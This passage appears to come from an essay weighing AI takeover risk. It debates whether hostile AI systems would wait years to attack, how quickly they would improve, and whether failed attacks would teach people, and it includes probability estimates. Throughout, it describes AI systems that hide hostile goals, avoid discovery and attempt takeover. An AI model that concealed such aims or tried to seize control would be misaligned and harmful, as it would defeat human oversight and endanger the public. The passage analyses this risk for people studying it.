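Another reply is that a capable system would know its estimate might be wrong and wait longer to be safe. In the simulation, every system would have to add about 6.4 years to its own estimate for there to be an even chance that none of the thousand attacked too soon. Some might wait that long, but it is much less likely that all of them would, particularly since each risks being discovered in the meantime or facing a more powerful rival with different aims.

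Developers will also fix many of the flaws that make early systems fail. In Go, AI went from beating some good players to beating the best within months, so hostile systems might not stay clumsy for long. The critic answers that Go programs improved by playing millions of games against themselves, and nobody can practise taking over the world. Self-driving cars may be a better comparison, because unusual events on real roads delayed them for years. Developers also have no reason to train an AI to run a worldwide conspiracy, but they do have strong reasons to improve its planning, persuasion and knowledge of computers, which a conspiracy would use.

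The remaining disagreement is about how people would react. The critic points out that the attacks of 11 September 2001 changed airport security for decades and that the Chernobyl disaster held back nuclear power. Karnofsky expects scattered incidents that do not stop the world from using AI. He compares them to the signs before a revolution, when people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning. People can also misread a warning, as OpenAI's staff did before the Hugging Face intrusion. A very clumsy attack might persuade people that AI is harmless.

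The risk depends heavily on whether people learn from failed attacks. Suppose ten hostile systems attack one after another, and the first has a 10% chance of success. If people learn nothing from the failures, every attack has that same chance, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. If every failure leads to precautions that halve the next attacker's chance, the total falls to about 19%. That is still a far greater risk of national catastrophe than any government would accept when licensing a power station.
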